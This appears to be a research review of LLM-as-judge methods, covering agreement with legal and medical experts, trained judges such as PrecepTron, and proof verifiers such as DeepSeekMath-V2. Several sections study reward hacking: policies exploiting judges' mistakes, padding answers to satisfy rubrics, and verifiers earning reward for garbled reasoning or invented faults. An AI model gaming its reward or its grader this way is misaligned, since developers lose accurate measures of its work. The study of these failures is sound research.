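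Rubrics can even hide differences that experts see easily. In JudgmentBench, another study that Nagl reviews, attorneys evaluated answers of three quality levels for 30 legal tasks. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order when they compared whole answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used rubrics. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs (0.38) than with rubrics (0.20). However, the test favored overall impressions because the researchers had created the quality levels by prompting, which made every aspect of an answer better or worse together, whereas real answers often do well on one issue and badly on another.

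### Claims of expert-level agreement

Many claims that judges have reached expert level rest on comparing a judge with the majority or average of several experts, but comparing individual experts only with each other. As with Gohr and colleagues' reconciled grades, this favors the judge, because the combined judgment of several experts has fewer random errors than one expert's. In Legal Research Bench, for example, judges from three providers had kappas of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three attorneys on 341 rubric items, while two attorneys had a kappa of 0.64 with each other.

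A rough correction reverses the result. Assume that half the items pass and that graders make independent errors. If two graders are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$\kappa = (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

A kappa of 0.64 means each attorney is right 90% of the time, so the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. An equally accurate fourth attorney would have a kappa of $0.8 \times 0.944$, or about 0.76, with that majority. The judges' scores imply the judges are right about 88% of the time, slightly less often than a single attorney.

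A fairer test measures the judge and a human expert against the same target. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts scored 50 exam answers from 0 to 10, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 between them. The researchers left out each expert in turn, and all three times a group of prompted language-model judges came closer to the other two experts' average than the left-out expert did.

But a judge can do better than the experts on the *LEXam* test by giving middling scores when they disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The answer reached the right conclusion but never cited the decisive section of the law. The first examiner considered this a serious failure, and the second accepted that the argument relied on the section without naming it. Three model judges gave 5.5, 5.5 and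 6. A score of 5.5 matches neither view of the answer, but it beats each examiner on the test because it is closer to the average of the other two examiners' scores than that examiner's own score is.

### Training a judge on experts' scores

Nearly all these judges were prompted models. An important exception is PrecepTron, which Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They trained it from Qwen3-32B with label-only SFT, using physicians' scores as targets, with no written reasoning. The full dataset has 9,217 scores by 11 physicians on answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, but each task used only 2 to 46 cases for training.

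The table gives the share of scores close to the physicians' score, meaning within 1 point on the five-point diagnosis scale or within 10% of full marks on the other tasks.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best prompted model | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published cases | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | At least 77% |
| Emergency diagnosis | 88% | 91% | At least 88% |
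| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% | 61% |
| Decisions about treatment and care | 95% | 84% | Below 95% |

PrecepTron improved on Qwen3-32B by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks. Putting five graded examples in the prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so SFT taught the model something that the prompting did not.

PrecepTron probably learned, in part, how generously these physicians grade. On structured diagnostic reasoning, GPT-5's average score was 15 percentage points below theirs, which could put many of its scores outside the 10% margin even if it ranked the answers well. On emergency diagnosis, training raised PrecepTron's accuracy but lowered its weighted kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. The comparison with physicians also favors PrecepTron, because its target was an agreed or average score where one existed. Still, these results show that label-only SFT can bring a judge's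 scores close to those of a particular group of experts.

The source of the labels may matter a great deal. *MedQA-CS* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GPT-4's scores for simulated medical consultations. On the diagnosis section, the fine-tuned model's scores correlated with experts' scores at below 0.3, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4. That test had only ten cases, and the model was much smaller than PrecepTron.

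Agreement with physicians also does not show that a rubric measures clinical reasoning. Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to grade GPT-5 when it had seen only the beginning of a case. After 50 tokens (about 40 words), GPT-5 scored at least 80% on four of five questions about treatment and care. The team suspects that the rubrics give marks for good guesses.

There is very little evidence on how well reinforcement-trained judges agree with domain experts. None of the studies cited here tests a judge known to be reinforcement-trained against experts in medicine, law, science or software. OPC-R1-8B comes closest, but it grades mathematical proofs. JudgeLRM agreed with PandaLM's human labels more often than an SFT judge did, but those labels are for general requests. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning would match the physicians' scores used to test PrecepTron better than PrecepTron's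 simple SFT did.

### Predicting what people prefer

There is more evidence on how well reinforcement-trained judges predict public preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE Preference, a benchmark built from 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. Each user wrote a request, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. A judge's accuracy is the share of votes it predicts correctly, excluding ties. The table compares these scores with scores on PPE Correctness, where each pair has one right answer and one wrong answer. J1 was trained on synthetic pairs and no Arena votes.

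| Judge | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| J1-8B | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1-70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% |

J1's training raised both scores by similar amounts at 8B (3.9 and 4.5 points), but at 70B it raised correctness by 7.2 points and preference by only 0.4. Whitehouse and colleagues used about 10,200 of the votes, so the 0.4-point gain is about 40 votes and could easily be chance. Perhaps the weak 8B model lacked basic skills that help with both tasks, and the 70B model already had them.

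Noisy votes are one possible reason for the small gain. Let $q$ be the chance that a voter picks the answer most people would prefer, and $s$ the share of pairs on which the judge picks that answer. The judge's accuracy is then

$$a = sq + (1-s)(1-q)$$

Even a model that always picked the majority's choice couldn't score above $q$. If $q$ is 70%, the untrained 70B model's score of 65.9% means it already picks the majority's choice on about 90% of pairs, which leaves little room to improve. If $q$ is 85%, it picks the majority's choice on only about 73%.

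PPE has only one vote per comparison, so the votes alone can't show which case is closer to the truth. In a sample of 160 comparisons for *Chatbot Arena* (2024), voters agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time. If voters and experts were equally reliable, 75% agreement would mean $q$ is about 85%. But that sample compared GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, and votes comparing PPE's 20 leading models are probably noisier. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found very low agreement on open-ended questions, even among careful annotators with clear guidelines.

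Noise can't be the whole explanation, because training on votes produces a different pattern. A reward model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), trained on about 100,000 Arena votes, scored 69.4% on PPE Preference and 60.3% on PPE Correctness. J1-70B is 3.1 points worse at predicting votes and 12.6 points better at recognizing correct answers. A judge can clearly be good at one task and mediocre at the other, though training may not account for the whole difference between these two, since they started from different models.

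Only about 16% of the PPE Preference requests involve mathematics, and many of the others have no single right answer, so better reasoning often helps little. Voters can also prefer an answer because they missed an error in it, and a judge that catches the error then disagrees with the vote. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap between voter–expert and expert–expert agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

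## Experiments that train another model on the judge's scores

The responses in JudgeBench, the Open Proof Corpus and PPE all come from models that had no access to the judge's scores. When a developer uses a judge to train another model, the scores change how that model responds. The model in training, usually called the policy, writes several responses to each request, the judge scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Any kind of response that the judge overrates therefore becomes more common. If this goes far enough, the policy's scores rise but its work does not improve, which is called reward hacking.

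Suppose a judge gives top marks to a kind of worthless response that makes up 1 in 1,000 of a policy's outputs. On a benchmark drawn from those outputs, this flaw would lower the judge's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. But if training the policy on the judge's scores raises the odds of such a response by 5% per step, these responses will make up half of all outputs after about 142 steps.

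Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2023. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimizing a policy against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the policy's score from a second, "gold" reward model. A judge's accuracy on fixed responses may not predict this problem. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports training runs designed to make exploitation likely. Policies exploited the more accurate of two judges (97.9%) in all three runs, and the less accurate one (93.3%) in only one.

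### Similar agreement, opposite results

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues ran this test on judges trained in different ways. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9 to provide the judges' training labels, and the same model later graded the finished policies on 1,000 new requests.

The judges started from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some went through label-only SFT on the scores. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, went through distilled SFT on the strong model's reasoning and scores, followed by GRPO. For a predicted score $\hat{s}$ and a correct score $s$, the GRPO reward was

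$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

or −1 if the judge gave no valid score.

According to Liu and colleagues, the GRPO stage mainly repaired formatting. After SFT, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for instance because they repeated endlessly, and GRPO cut this to under 1%. The reward formula may explain why. In a group of eight judgments where one is malformed, three are exactly right, three are off by one point and one is off by two, the malformed judgment gets an advantage of −2.64. The exact ones get +0.40 and the one that is off by two gets +0.32, so training on this group teaches the judge a lot about formatting and very little about accuracy. If 5–10% of judgments are malformed, between a third and a little over half of groups of eight will contain at least one.

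The team then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, if the judge puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, the reward is 7.4. Responses that would otherwise get the same whole-number score can therefore get different rewards.

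In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha with the strong model, multiplied by 100, on 738 responses. The last column shows how the policies did when the strong model graded them.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies trained on its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Label-only SFT | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Label-only SFT | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
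| 4B, reasoning | GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning | Distilled SFT, then GRPO | 85.9 | Grades kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | Distilled SFT, then GRPO | 89.3 | Grades kept rising |

Nearly all the policies ended close to the top score of 9 from their own judge. With label-only judges, the grades the strong model gave the policies rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and usually led to a higher peak, but even the 14B judge did not prevent the fall. A penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

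Rubrics did not prevent reward hacking either, although they raised agreement. The strong model wrote a rubric for each request, and agreement rose from 41.7 to 60.9 for the untrained 14B judge and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the fine-tuned one. Since 89.7 is the highest agreement in the table, a developer choosing a judge by agreement would have picked one that led to reward hacking.

The 4B reasoning judge's agreement was almost 4 points lower, yet the policies trained on its scores kept getting higher grades from the strong model. On these 738 responses, its agreement was practically the same as that of the 8B judge trained only with GRPO, whose policies ended in reward hacking.

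Longer reasoning helped. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three 8B judges on the strong model's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. The judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment, and their agreement was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. The low-effort judge led to the worst reward hacking and the high-effort judge to the highest grades. (The low-effort judge also had only 125,000 training examples, because the team dropped those on which the strong model's low-effort and high-effort scores differed.)

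Reasoning alone was not enough, though. Policies trained on a 1.7B reasoning judge still got worse eventually, and Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, without fine-tuning, produced little improvement.

In a smaller experiment with pairwise judges, again only the judge without reasoning led to reward hacking. After fine-tuning, an 8B judge matched the strong model's choices 90.0% of the time without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments instead of eight, and training took about six times as long.

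### What the strong model's grades measure

The high grades came largely from outputs that also misled the strong model, gpt-oss-120b. The distilled judges had learned to score much as it does, including where it is wrong, so a policy that exploited their mistakes could earn high grades from it too. Regrading with the model that supplied the labels cannot reveal mistakes it shares with the distilled judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's, and it likewise warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

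A different grader did not expose the problem. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, the Llama policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6% with GPT-4.1 as the grader, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI, but the benchmark used different requests and a different method of comparison.

The distilled judges were therefore better in the limited sense that their scores stayed close to gpt-oss-120b's even on the unusual responses that training produced, while the other judges' scores did not. The experiment has no human grades to test whether the distilled judges were also better at recognizing good answers.

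The results also don't favor reinforcement learning over SFT. Policies learned to hack the reward when the judge was trained with GRPO alone, but their grades rose when the judge went through distilled SFT before GRPO. Liu and colleagues did not train policies on a judge that had gone through distilled SFT alone, so it is unknown how much GRPO contributed beyond the formatting. The label-only judges had neither room to reason nor access to the strong model's reasoning, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

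### Rubrics that leave things out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific requests, each with its own rubric. A prompted model acted as the judge, deciding which criteria a response met. They also used three graders that had no part in the training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the graders on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the other, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% of both.

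Every 25 steps, the team measured what share of the criteria for which a policy had just started to earn credit were rejected by all three graders. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving. The large difference in agreement predicted the result here, unlike the small differences among Liu and colleagues' judges.

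The better judge still couldn't make up for gaps in the rubrics. When the three graders used the rubrics, they preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge to the original model on 85.8% of requests. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

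Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. A policy can therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it is wrong. This explanation is based on correlations, and the team ran each setting only once.

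Researchers are studying several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, and *RubricArmor* repairs rubrics before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) put known biases into a judge to detect when a policy starts to exploit them.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

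Mathematical proofs allow a stricter test, because experts can check whether the policy's final proofs are correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a proof verifier by reinforcement learning, then used it to train a proof-writing model.

Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier receives a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists any faults and gives a score. If the format is right, its reward is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the experts' score.

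This reward has a serious gap, because a verifier that gives a flawed proof a 0 receives the full reward even if the fault it reports doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses as well, and used the ratings to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented fault can receive no reward.

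With this check, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these quality ratings, so part of the rise could reflect analyses that it overrates, which is a risk with any judge used in training.

The proof writer, called the generator, has to grade its own work. It writes a proof and then an analysis that ends in a score. Its reward is

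$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is the accuracy of the generator's own score, calculated as for the verifier, multiplied by the quality rating of its analysis. The table gives the reward when that rating is perfect and the format is right.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
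| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than denying it, and fixing the fault pays better still.

As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the verifier needs new labeled proofs. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling. The verifier analyzes each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. Between rounds, the team also used rejection-sampling SFT to combine the skills of verifier and generator in one model, which became the next verifier.

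At test time, the system kept a pool of proofs for each problem, analyzed each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

These grades are much better evidence of real improvement than a rising score from another model, but they measure the whole system, including the very large search. Shao and colleagues did not train a generator on the scores of an SFT verifier, or of a verifier without the second check, so the results don't show that the second check, or training the verifier with more than SFT, was necessary. FARE, which was trained by SFT alone, has also served as a verifier in training.

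### Proof verifiers in 2026

Later work supports the decision to check a verifier's reasons. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at first rewarded a verifier only for its verdict. Garbled or repetitive reasoning that happened to end in the right verdict earned full reward and became more common. Once such reasoning appeared, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps. The team then added a second model that cancels the reward for such reasoning. It looks only for signs such as repetition and unsupported conclusions, so unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it would pass a fluent description of an error that doesn't exist. The trained verifiers were 5 to 10 points more accurate than their starting models on the team's own test. The team used them to choose among finished proofs and did not train a prover on their scores.

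*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach a correct verdict for poor reasons. It tested 11 models on 888 proofs that experts had annotated in detail. The average balanced F1, which combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, dropped by 9 points when both the verdict and the reasons had to be right.

One of the models was gpt-oss-120b, which produced all the labels in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It accepted 95% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. When Kong and colleagues gave it the experts' annotations and asked it to check other models' reasons against them, it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. They rewarded their own verifier with the same kind of check when they trained it with GRPO.

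A small, untrained judge can also provide useful rewards when it is given a grading scheme. In *QED-Nano* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs, first by SFT on 7,500 proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2 and then by reinforcement learning. To provide the rewards, gpt-oss-20b scored each proof from 0 to 7 using a scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for the problem. The finished model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could revise its work at length.

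Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built on DeepSeekMath-V2 more directly. They made two specialized versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. They trained one by SFT on another model's proofs and verifications, and the other by reinforcement learning for proof writing, with rewards based on DeepSeek's. They then tested both as verifiers on 300 proofs, counting a proof as accepted only if every judgment gave it full marks. Three outside models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, labeled the proofs.

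| Verifier | Judgments per proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| After SFT | 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialized versions | 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The SFT version accepted the fewest wrong proofs of any single model. Its training data included 236,000 verifications, while the other version had been trained only to write proofs, so the result isn't a fair comparison of the methods. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to miss different errors. The team could tolerate rejecting so many correct proofs because a rejected proof stayed in the pool for revision, whereas accepting a wrong one ended the search.

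If each judgment has a 5% chance of catching a fault, the chance that 64 judgments all miss it is only about 4%. But repetition, like voting, doesn't help with a fault that the verifier never detects. One of the accepted proofs relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. The original model and both specialized versions had given the proof full marks in all 24 judgments.

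The system entered the 2026 IMO, where official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifier had estimated about 32, and the three outside models that graded the proofs afterwards also gave about 32. Both estimates were too high because of the same two problems. The official graders had given each of them one point.
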